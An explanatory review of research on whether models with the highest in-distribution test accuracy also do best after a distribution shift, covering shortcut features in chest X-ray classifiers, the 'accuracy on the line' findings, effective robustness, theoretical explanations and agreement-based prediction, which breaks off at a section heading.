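# Does the best in-distribution score predict worse out-of-distribution behaviour?

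## The question and how it is measured

Developers of machine-learning models need to estimate how well a model will handle examples it was not trained on. They usually set part of the data aside before training, score every candidate model on that part, and keep the one with the highest score. This works as long as later data resemble the data set aside, but they often differ, for example because a hospital buys a different scanner or a wildlife camera is moved to another forest. Researchers have studied for years whether the model with the best score on data like the training data is still a good choice after such a change, and their results conflict.

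The choice goes wrong in one study of chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana. They assembled five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each training institution. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each institution varied. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

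Of the five networks, the one that scored highest on new X-rays from the two training institutions (0.899) scored lowest on X-rays from Indiana (0.641). Nearly all the cases in its training data came from Mount Sinai. The network trained on an even split of cases scored lowest at the training institutions (0.739) and highest in Indiana (0.732).

The likely reason is that a network can tell where an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the source, and it classified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images correctly, partly by detecting a metal token that technicians place in the corner. If almost every pneumonia case comes from one hospital, a network can predict pneumonia well by recognising that hospital, but this method fails on images from elsewhere.

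The case has weaknesses. Each cohort had its own in-distribution test images, so 0.899 and 0.739 are scores on different tests. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, and the confidence intervals around 0.641 and 0.732 overlap. The same study also found the opposite result among three networks trained on the unaltered data, where the network with the best in-distribution score also scored best in Indiana. The network trained only on NIH data scored 0.750 in-distribution and 0.725 in Indiana, the one trained only on Mount Sinai data scored 0.802 and 0.756, and the one trained on both scored 0.931 and 0.815.

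**In-distribution (ID)** data come from the same source as the training data, and a **held-out test set** is a portion of ID data that developers keep out of training. **Out-of-distribution (OOD)** data, or shifted data, come from a source that differs from the training data in a stated way. A **checkpoint** is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, at one point in training. One run can produce dozens of checkpoints, from which developers must choose. A **core feature** is a property of the input whose relation to the label holds after the shift, such as the clouding of an infected lung. A **shortcut feature**, which many papers call a spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but predicts it less well, or wrongly, after the shift. The metal token is a shortcut feature for the Indiana X-rays, but it would still be a useful clue for a network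 that only read X-rays from the same two institutions, with the same rates of disease.

The ID score can still identify the best candidate after a shift if every candidate's score drops by about the same amount. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals, but that drop does not by itself make the ID score a bad guide for choosing among them. The choice depends on how the candidates rank, and testing whether the ranking holds after a shift requires many candidates.

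### One point per model

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard form of the experiment. Researchers train many models on the same ID data, varying the architecture, the amount of training data, the random seed and so on, and score each model on an ID test set and an OOD test set. They then plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. The models in the plot are called the **model population**. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models this way, and on many pairs of datasets the points lay close to a rising straight line.

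The line is straight only after a change of scale. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a five-point gain removes a larger share of the errors when accuracy is already high. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half. Miller and colleagues therefore use the **probit scale**, which applies the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution, written Φ⁻¹, to each accuracy. The probit of 95% is the point on a standard bell curve with 95% of the area to its left, about 1.645. An accuracy of 50% maps to 0, 80% to 0.84, 90% to 1.28 and 99% to 2.33. On this scale, the gain from 50% to 55% is 0.13 and the gain from 90% to 95% is 0.36.

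In a hypothetical population where every model's OOD probit equals its ID probit minus 0.5, a model with 95% ID accuracy has 87.4% OOD accuracy, one with 80% has 63.4%, and one with 50% has 30.9%. The gap between the two accuracies grows from 7.6 to 19.1 points as ID accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, although the probits lie on a straight line.

Two numbers usually summarise such a plot. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 (all points on a falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (all points on a rising line). R-squared is the share of the variation in OOD scores that the fitted line accounts for, and with a single predictor it equals the square of r. Miller and colleagues report an R-squared of 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a later re-creation of it. Correlations of 0.9 and −0.9 both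 give an R-squared of 0.81, so R-squared alone does not show whether OOD scores rise or fall as in-distribution scores rise.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, write the condition for a line as

|Φ⁻¹(acc_ID(f)) − a · Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD(f))| ≤ ε for every model f,

with a fixed number a and a small tolerance ε. (They centre the scores on their averages before computing r, so the missing intercept does no harm.) A positive a gives accuracy on the line. A negative a gives an **inverse line**, on which models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. They count any r between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak. They also kept adding models until one more changed the correlation by less than 1%, which for one dataset of tissue images took 610 models. Many published correlations rest on a few dozen.

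### Effective robustness

Once there is a line, one can ask which models depart from it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of two models. Model A has 80% accuracy on the ordinary test set and 75% on the shifted one. Model B has 90% and 76%. B is ahead on the shifted data, but it also started ten points higher and lost far more on the way. To separate the two effects they fit a baseline β, which gives the OOD accuracy one would expect at each ID accuracy, and define **effective robustness** as what is left over:

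ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

On the invented line above, β predicts 63.4% for A and 78.3% for B, so A's effective robustness is +11.6 points and B's is −2.3 points.

Effective robustness alone does not show which model is more accurate on the shifted data, where B is still ahead by one point. Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy that a training method produces. The two measures can differ widely. On a test of small changes between video frames, models trained to withstand tiny adversarial changes to an image had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. For one common architecture, the same kind of training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points.

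*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses "effective robustness" for a different quantity, the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy. It notes that the ratio and Taori's definition rank models identically when their ID accuracies match but can disagree when those accuracies differ. For example, the models with 95% and 80% ID accuracy both sit exactly on the invented line, so both have zero effective robustness in Taori's sense, but their ratios are 0.92 and 0.79 because the ratio rises with ID accuracy along this line.

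### Five patterns

A rising line is one of five shapes that the points can take.

| Pattern | What the plot shows | Result of choosing the highest ID score |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | OOD accuracy climbs with ID accuracy | The chosen model is at or near the top on shifted data |
| Vertical line | ID accuracy is nearly equal, OOD accuracy varies widely | The score cannot separate the candidates |
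| Flat low line | Every model fails on the shifted data | The choice hardly matters; the task needs other data or another method |
| No trend | A shapeless cloud | Little better than drawing a model at random |
| Falling line | OOD accuracy drops as ID accuracy climbs | The chosen model is among the worst on shifted data |

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, 2022) compared more than 31,000 networks across 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. The networks had already learned to classify photographs and were then trained further on new tasks. The team found every pattern in the table except the falling line, and advised developers to keep maximising ID accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, 2022) then found falling lines on several real datasets,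 including one that Wenzel and colleagues had used.

The vertical line is a sign of **underspecification**, which means that the training data and the ID score do not determine which of several differently generalising models training produces. The usual example is Camelyon17, where models learn to detect breast cancer in tissue images and are then tested on images from an unfamiliar hospital. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on the new hospital. Wenzel and colleagues doubted that the ID test is merely too easy to tell good networks from bad, because the same architectures should then come out ahead on every dataset, and in their results the order looked largely random. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which studies what happens when the mix of labels from each data source changes, also found that models with similar ID scores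 varied widely on shifted data. The score there was accuracy on whichever group of examples a model handled worst.

Teney and colleagues also attribute plots with no clear trend between ID and OOD accuracy to underspecification, on tasks hard enough that ID accuracy varies too. When OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, they call the problem misspecification, meaning that training leads the model to rely on whatever lowers its training error, and some of that reduces its accuracy after the shift.

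### What a correlation belongs to

Each model contributes one point, so the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores can only be measured across several models. It depends on both the set of models and the pair of distributions, and changing either can change its sign.

Teney and colleagues demonstrated this with their own Camelyon17 models. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. When they plotted each network separately, OOD accuracy fell in nearly every plot as ID accuracy rose slightly. Then they put all ten networks in one plot and kept only the models that had trained for ten passes. These points formed a vertical line, with no sign of the decline. Similarly, a study that discards models with less than the best ID accuracy cannot find a trade-off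 even if one exists, because it keeps only a thin slice of the plot.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares 326 image models on many measures of quality and finds that the relation between OOD robustness and resistance to adversarial images also depends on the network's design. Higher OOD robustness is associated with lower resistance among convolutional networks, the older of two main designs, and with higher resistance among transformers. The negative relation among convolutional networks disappears when they train on a larger version of the same image collection.

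The answer can depend on which pair of distributions is compared. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, Kutlu and Çolak (2026) trained nine deep networks on one set of children's heart recordings and tested them on two others. The network with the best in-distribution score, an AUC of 0.903, was practically level with the leaders on the first new set but seventh of nine on the second. Computed from their published scores, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance is about 0.14 for the first new set and 0.34 for the second. Leaving out one network that failed badly lowers the 0.34 to 0.02, so a correlation over nine models can depend heavily on one of them.

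The choice of ID test set can reverse a conclusion. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ID test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when a YFCC test set was used instead. Each group scored low on the ID test from the other group's data source, so the baseline predicted a low out-of-distribution score for it, and it looked robust by comparison.

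### Three questions in one

"Do higher scores mean worse behaviour on new data?" can mean three things, and people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

The question can mean whether, across a population of models, those with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse out of distribution. This is the right question for someone choosing among finished models, and a scatter plot of the two scores shows the answer. The plot does not show what would happen if one of those models were trained for longer.

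The question can also mean **whether later checkpoints of one run do worse**, which matters to someone deciding when to stop training. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, later checkpoints of networks trained to imitate another network gained OOD accuracy, but less than their ID gains predicted, based on a line fitted to 24 finished models. (Those models cover only 82.5% to 89.3% ID accuracy, a narrow range for fitting a line.) Effective robustness, which is OOD accuracy relative to that line, therefore fell, so the same run could reasonably be described as getting better or worse. The choice of score matters here too. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds that the checkpoint with the best OOD accuracy in one run is among the worst on OOD perplexity, a measure that grows when a model gives little probability to the right answer.

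The question can also be **whether the model has learned worse features**. A network turns its input into internal features, and its last layer makes a decision by drawing a boundary through them, so good features can still give bad answers if the boundary is badly placed. One of Kutlu and Çolak's networks scored 0.601 on the more varied of their two new datasets. When they fitted a new, simple classifier to the same features, using labels from that dataset, it scored 0.925. They conclude that the information was present and the boundary was in the wrong place. That may be right, but the dataset pools six smaller collections, and the new classifier could be detecting which collection a recording came from, much as the pneumonia networks detected the hospital.

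## Why models with higher test accuracy usually do better on shifted data

The evidence that accuracy on shifted data rises with test accuracy came from concern about overfitting to test sets. By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for almost ten years. If each new design owed part of its score to quirks of those images, the models with the highest scores would also be the most overrated. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new versions of both test sets.

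They copied the original procedures closely. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. They gave crowd workers the original instructions for sorting the photographs and kept 10,000. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection behind the original dataset. They then scored a decade's worth of models on the old and the new images.

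Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking barely changed. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and stayed first, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1% and stayed 31st. On ImageNet, the leader fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and dropped to third, and the model that had been fourth became first. AlexNet, a network from 2012, ranked 64th on both the original and the new ImageNet images.

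### Why a drop for every model need not change the ranking

Straight lines fitted the results well even without the probit scale. In percentage points, the lines were

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 on CIFAR-10, and

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 on ImageNet.

The constant at the end lowers every model's score equally, so only the slope affects the gap between two models. On the CIFAR-10 line, a model with 95% accuracy on the old images gets about 88% on the new ones, and a model with 90% gets about 79%, so the gap grows from 5 points to about 8.5. Any line with a positive slope preserves the ranking, however far the scores fall.

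Models scatter a little around the line, so models with similar scores can swap ranks. The ImageNet models that traded first place differed by 0.4 points on the old images, and each new score had a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way.

The slopes are also evidence against the original worry that later models had mainly adapted to the old images. If they had, their lead would shrink on new images and the slope would be below 1. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new images by the same amount. They think the new images were just slightly harder, and they showed how easily the selection of images can cause this. For each image, they recorded the share of crowd workers who had picked it as an example of its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when the new set matched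 the original's shares, but 2.1 points higher when it contained the most frequently picked images. On both new sets, the relationship between the models' original and new accuracies stayed close to a line.

Part of the drop was an artefact of how the new ImageNet test set was built. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the workers' choices again and corrected for a statistical bias in the set's construction, which left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. This lowers the estimate of how much accuracy the models lost, but gives no reason to doubt their order.

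### From rebuilt test sets to other shifts

The line might have held only because a rebuilt test set is a mild shift, so Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. For models without special robustness training, the ImageNet score accounted for nearly all the variation in scores on the rebuilt set, now called ImageNet-V2 (R-squared 1.00). R-squared was 0.95 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and 0.95 and 0.83 on frames from two video collections. Taori and colleagues attribute the lowest value to small test sets and to categories that match ImageNet's poorly.

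Most techniques meant to make models more robust left them on the line. The main exception was training on far more data, and even that helped little on ImageNet-V2. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram photographs were 1.5 points above it. Another network, trained on 300 million images, was 0.23 points below the line.

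The line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on shifted data did bend on ImageNet-A, which contains only images that the network ResNet-50 got wrong. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, whatever their exact accuracy. Above that point, scores climb steeply as ImageNet accuracy increases.

Miller and colleagues then tested their much larger set of models on other kinds of shift. These are some of the R-squared values they found, all on the probit scale.

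| Kind of shift | Training data and shifted data | R-squared | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt test set | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| Rebuilt test set | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| Rebuilt test set | ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Other benchmark with compatible classes | CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | 0.991 | 949 |
| Other benchmark with compatible classes | CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 0.995 | 456 |
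| Artificial change | CIFAR-10 to the same images with fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Artificial change | CIFAR-10 to the same images with altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| Artificial change | Rendered objects to new lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Change in real use | Satellite images, 2002–2013 to 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Change in real use | Wildlife cameras to new locations, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
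| Change in real use | Wildlife cameras to new locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

The satellite score is a model's accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst, so the line for that data reflects changes in both date and region.

The models on these lines have little in common. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by looking up the most similar training images, lie on the same CIFAR-10 line as modern neural networks. Miller and colleagues also varied one thing at a time. They changed the size of the models and the settings of the training algorithm, scored networks after every pass through the data, and trained models on random subsets of between 1% and 80% of the training images. R-squared on CIFAR-10.2 was 0.99 each time. More data from the same source, or longer training, moved a model up the line but not off it. (Fine-tuned and zero-shot models,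 which learned from other data first, sometimes do leave it.)

Existing theory did not predict that models with higher ID accuracy would usually have higher OOD accuracy. In the classical results, a model's ID and OOD accuracy can differ by no more than some measure of distance between the two distributions. If that distance is 0.2, a model with 90% ID accuracy could have anything from 70% to 100% OOD accuracy, and a model with 85% could have anything from 65% to 100%, so the bound does not determine which model does better on the shifted data.

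Miller and colleagues conjecture that for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, the line predicts the accuracy of every conventionally trained model that learned only from the ID data to within one percentage point. Replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses can break this rule by moving the model above the line, but it also makes the model less accurate on both test sets.

### Where the line fails

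The link between test accuracy and accuracy on shifted data fails most clearly on Camelyon17, a breast cancer dataset of small image patches from tissue samples. The training patches come from several hospitals, and the models are then tested on patches from a new hospital that stains and scans its slides differently. Models with equal in-distribution accuracy ranged from chance level to 95% accuracy at the new hospital.

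Miller and colleagues looked for causes of the spread on Camelyon17. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove it, and starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Heavy data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced the spread but did not eliminate it. They also suspected that patches from the same slide are so alike that the test set contains far fewer independent examples than patches. To test this, they built CIFAR-10 test sets from many altered copies of a few images, and OOD scores became more erratic. Doing the same to the training set had a much smaller effect. Some of the spread on Camelyon17 may therefore come from the test set rather than the models.

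A second failure is harder to attribute to the test set. When Miller and colleagues added random noise independently to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, R-squared was 0.44, compared with 0.990 for fog, which looks like a more complicated change.

### A setting in which the line must appear

Recht and colleagues sketched one explanation, in which every image has a difficulty, every model has a skill, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty). If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean m and variance v, the probit of a model's accuracy is (skill − m) / √(v + 1). A harder test set lowers every model's score, but the more skilful models still score higher. If the models' accuracies on two such test sets are plotted against each other on the probit scale, the points always fall on a straight line. Recht and colleagues offered this only as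 an illustration, and it assumes much of what needs explaining, because each model has a single skill that applies to both test sets.

Miller and colleagues start with a model of the data. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input x made of d numbers. The input equals y times a fixed vector μ, plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. A linear classifier has a vector of weights θ and predicts the sign of θ·x, the weighted sum of the input's coordinates.

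Its accuracy follows in three steps.

1. The classifier is right when y(θ·x) is positive.
2. The quantity y(θ·x) has a normal distribution with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ.
3. The probability that it is positive is therefore Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), so Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

On the probit scale, then, accuracy is a ratio of signal to noise. This is why the scale suits such plots.

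Now the data shift. The vector μ becomes αμ + βΔ, and σ becomes γσ. Here α rescales the old signal, γ rescales the noise, and Δ is a vector of length 1 that points in a random direction, with β setting how strongly it acts. Putting the new values into step 3 gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (β/(γσ)) · cos(θ, Δ),

where cos(θ, Δ) is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the direction of the shift. The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second is each classifier's departure from it.

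In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d. The theorem makes this precise. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √(2 log(2/δ) / d).

With 100,000 dimensions, β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.004, which allows a model near 80% accuracy to deviate from the line by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. With ten dimensions it is 0.43, so a model with a predicted accuracy of 81.5% on the line could have anything from 68% to 91%. The theorem covers one classifier at a time, but extending it to 1,000 at once only raises the 0.004 to 0.007.

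For example, if the slope is 0.7 and we ignore the small departure, a classifier with 90% in-distribution accuracy has a probit of 1.282. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.897, and Φ(0.897) is about 81.5%, the predicted accuracy on shifted data. The same calculation gives about 87.5% for a classifier with 95% in-distribution accuracy and 94.8% for one with 99%. The classifiers lose 8.5, 7.5 and 4.2 points, and their ranking stays the same.

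The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but in simulations with 100,000 dimensions, Miller and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour and other nonlinear methods followed the same line.

### The assumption behind the theorem

The result depends on the assumption that **the direction of the shift is independent of the model**. In the example of a new hospital, this would mean that the change of stain and scanner is unrelated to the features the classifier learned to use. Without independence, the cosine may not be small, and it can differ between classifiers.

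An adversary who chooses Δ after inspecting the classifiers can therefore move them off the line. Pretraining can break independence in a way that helps, since the extra data may contain information about the shift and raise a model above the line. Shortcut features also break independence, but they do harm. In an example with the same slope of 0.7 and the same values β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, the shift weakens a shortcut. One classifier has 90% ID accuracy and relies on the shortcut, so its cosine with Δ is −0.8. Another has 80% ID accuracy and ignores the shortcut, so its cosine is 0. After the shift, the first classifier gets 69.0% and the second gets 72.2%.

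The Gaussian model also explains why the linear relationship fails under pixel noise. Coordinates in real images are not independent, since neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together. If the covariance matrix Σ records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together, the ID probit is θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ). Adding independent noise of variance s² changes it to θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²). The denominator grows by the largest proportion for classifiers that rely on directions in which ordinary images hardly vary, so no single slope fits every classifier. If the noise instead has the same covariance as the images, up to a constant factor, the denominator grows by the same proportion for every θ and the line should return.

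Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, R-squared rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This result supports the theory better than the lines it was built to reproduce, because the theory predicted which change would restore the line. The theory still does not explain why fog leaves the line intact, and Miller and colleagues present it as a candidate explanation, based on a model of the data far simpler than any real collection of images.

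### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) assume nothing about the shape of the data. They start from the observation that image classifiers tend to get the same images right. On ImageNet, the probability that two models are both right or both wrong is about 0.25 higher than it would be if they made their mistakes independently.

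Mania and Sra's main quantity is the **dominance probability**, the chance that the weaker of two models gets an example right and the stronger one gets it wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, it was below 0.09 for every pair and below 0.05 for 76% of pairs. Better models are mostly right where worse models are right, and also on other examples. Mania and Sra call the models ordered if the dominance probability is zero for every pair.

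Mania and Sra also require the shift to be moderate. For any three models, they group the examples by which of the three get them right. No group's share may rise or fall much after the shift, except for the examples that all three get right or all three get wrong, since these move all the scores equally. Between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, each group's share fell by at most 31% or rose by at most 38%, give or take less than one percentage point.

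Together, the two conditions produce a roughly linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data. When models are ordered, a stronger model's lead consists entirely of examples that it gets right and the weaker one gets wrong. If the shift changes the share of such examples only moderately, the lead on the new data is roughly proportional to the lead on the original data. With the ImageNet figures and perfectly ordered models, a ten-point lead would guarantee a lead of at least 4.8 points on ImageNet-V2, but a lead of less than about three points would not guarantee any lead there.

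Two invented examples from Mania and Sra show that neither condition is enough alone. In both, three models start with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%.

- The models are ordered, but the shift is large. Their accuracies become 50%, 90% and 90%, which is far from a straight line.
- The shift is as moderate as the one to ImageNet-V2, but the models make independent mistakes. Their accuracies become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, and the middle model drops to last place.

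If the models in the second example were ordered, the middle one could be at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two.

The theorem's guarantee is weaker than the pattern observed in practice. On CIFAR-10.1, some rare groups of examples became up to 2.7 times as common. The theorem guarantees very little for a change that large, yet the models still lie close to a line. Mania and Sra also leave open why models resemble each other, which could be due to their training data, their design or something else.

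### Evidence from language models

Newer work on language models points to the data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints using loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the correct text. They plotted loss on general web text against loss on the correct answers to test questions, and the points followed smooth rising curves of the form

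L_test ≈ K · (L_web − E_web)^κ + E_test,

where the two E terms are the lowest losses the model could reach and K and κ are fitted numbers. Model size, context length and the settings of the training algorithm hardly moved the curve. Nor did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different design. Changing the pretraining data moved it a lot.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues published losses for two Llama models of the same design, each with 417 million parameters. One was pretrained on The Pile, a mixed collection of text, and the other on the educational web pages of FineWeb-Edu. The Pile model had a lower average loss on five sets of general text (3.41 against 3.58), partly because one set was drawn from The Pile itself. On the test questions, it had a higher average loss (4.68 against 4.04). It was worse on all five tests, although most of the difference came from the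 multiple-choice exam MMLU. Lower loss on general text is therefore a good guide for choosing among models with the same pretraining data, but it can mislead when the data differ. These models are tiny by current standards, and the study had no matched pairs of ID and OOD test sets, so the comparison with image classifiers is loose.

A smooth loss curve also does not guarantee correct answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the Mamba model's loss followed the curve even though the model never did better than chance.

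For language models fine-tuned on a single task, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) assumes that better in-distribution performance probably brings better out-of-distribution performance. Before comparing results across several shifted test sets, the study subtracts the part of each result that in-distribution performance predicts. Otherwise, the results would seem related just because some checkpoints are better at everything.

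### Evidence from tables of data

Banks, hospitals and governments keep much of their data in tables, where each row is a person or a case. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.81 between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy for 19 methods run on 15 tasks with this kind of data. ID accuracy and the change in the mix of labels together accounted for 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy.

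These figures pool all the tasks, and some tasks are easier than others both before and after the shift. That alone produces a positive correlation, even if the ranking of methods within each task is unreliable. The mix of labels changes in the same way for every method on a given task, so this change helps explain why accuracy drops by 34 points on one task and 1 point on another, but it cannot help in choosing between methods.

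Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared nine recent models within each task. These models were pretrained on many tables and can label the rows of a new one without further training. On three of the TableShift tasks, models with higher ID scores tended to have higher OOD scores. The exception was a task about repaying home loans, where ID scores (measured by AUC) ranged only from 0.70 to 0.74 and the two models with the highest OOD scores had middling ID scores. The ID test set for that task has just 278 rows, so the ranking of models within such a narrow range may be partly due to chance. *TabFSBench* (2025) also reports a positive relation between ID and OOD scores when the shift affects the set of input columns.

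*DeconDTN-Toolkit* found no strong correlation between ID and OOD scores when the mix of labels from each data source changed, but the size of that change predicted OOD scores well. However, it compared only five training runs that differed in their random seed. Such runs tend to have similar ID scores, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

A high R-squared can also be misleading. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether working adults in California earn more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on other US states and Puerto Rico. They trained one version of each classifier on the original table and another on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model produces from each row written as a sentence. Many of the embedding versions gave the same answer for everybody. In one set of classifiers tested on Puerto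 Rico, 62% did so.

All the collapsed classifiers have identical scores, so they fall on a single point in the plot. These overlapping points raised R-squared well above its value for the original table, although the classifiers that still worked showed no linear trend. Because most workers in Puerto Rico earn less than $50,000, the collapsed classifiers appeared to be among the most accurate there. Replacing accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises a model for ignoring the rarer class, only partly fixed the problem. Mattioli and colleagues also found a case where the linear trend held for classifiers trained on the original table but not for those trained on embeddings of the same rows.

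## Predicting accuracy on shifted data from agreement between models

All the plots described so far require labels for the shifted data, which developers often don't have. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a diagnostic system that was trained on data from patients in Beijing and Shanghai and may be used in hospitals in Guangzhou. Those hospitals have plenty of images, but a doctor would have to diagnose each one before anyone could measure the system's accuracy there. Without those labels, nobody can check whether models with higher in-distribution accuracy are also more accurate in Guangzhou.

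Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, partly solved the problem of predicting out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy without labels. They measured **agreement**, the share of inputs on which two models give the same prediction. Anyone with a few models and some unlabelled shifted inputs can calculate it. They plotted each pair of models as a point, with in-distribution (ID) agreement on the horizontal axis and OOD agreement on the vertical axis, both on the probit scale.

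Baek and colleagues compared these plots with the usual accuracy plots for hundreds of neural networks. They reported three regularities, which together they call **agreement on the line**:

- When the accuracies lay close to a line (R-squared of at least 0.95), the agreements did too.
- In those cases, the two lines had almost the same slope and offset.
- When the accuracies were only weakly related (R-squared of 0.75 or less), so were the agreements.

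The thresholds only sort the main datasets into two groups. Across a wider range of shifts, the two lines came closer together as R-squared rose. These are the results for seven of the eight main shifts.

| Shifted data | Accuracy: slope, offset | Accuracy: R-squared | Agreement: slope, offset | Agreement: R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.84, −0.22 | 0.999 | 0.86, −0.21 | 0.997 |
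| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.77, −0.29 | 0.999 | 0.84, −0.23 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.95, −0.31 | 0.997 | 0.97, −0.27 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.83, −0.23 | 0.995 | 0.87, −0.24 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 0.95, −0.16 | 0.998 | 0.95, −0.12 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.70, −0.04 | 0.738 | 0.41, −0.09 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.37, 0.05 | 0.263 | 0.38, 0.08 | 0.226 |

Among the shifts with strong linear trends, only CIFAR-10.2 had a difference in slope too large to attribute to chance. There is less evidence that weak agreement accompanies weakly related accuracies, because only two of the eight main shifts were of that kind.

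The match is surprising because two models can agree on a wrong answer. Earlier work found that two networks of the same design, trained with different random seeds, agree on ID data about as often as they are right, provided their combined confidence is accurate. That result does not cover pairs with different designs, and agreement and accuracy differed for most of the pairs Baek and colleagues examined. The match also seemed to hold only for neural networks. The accuracies of random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same line as those of the networks, but their agreements followed a line with a different slope.

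### From agreement to a predicted accuracy

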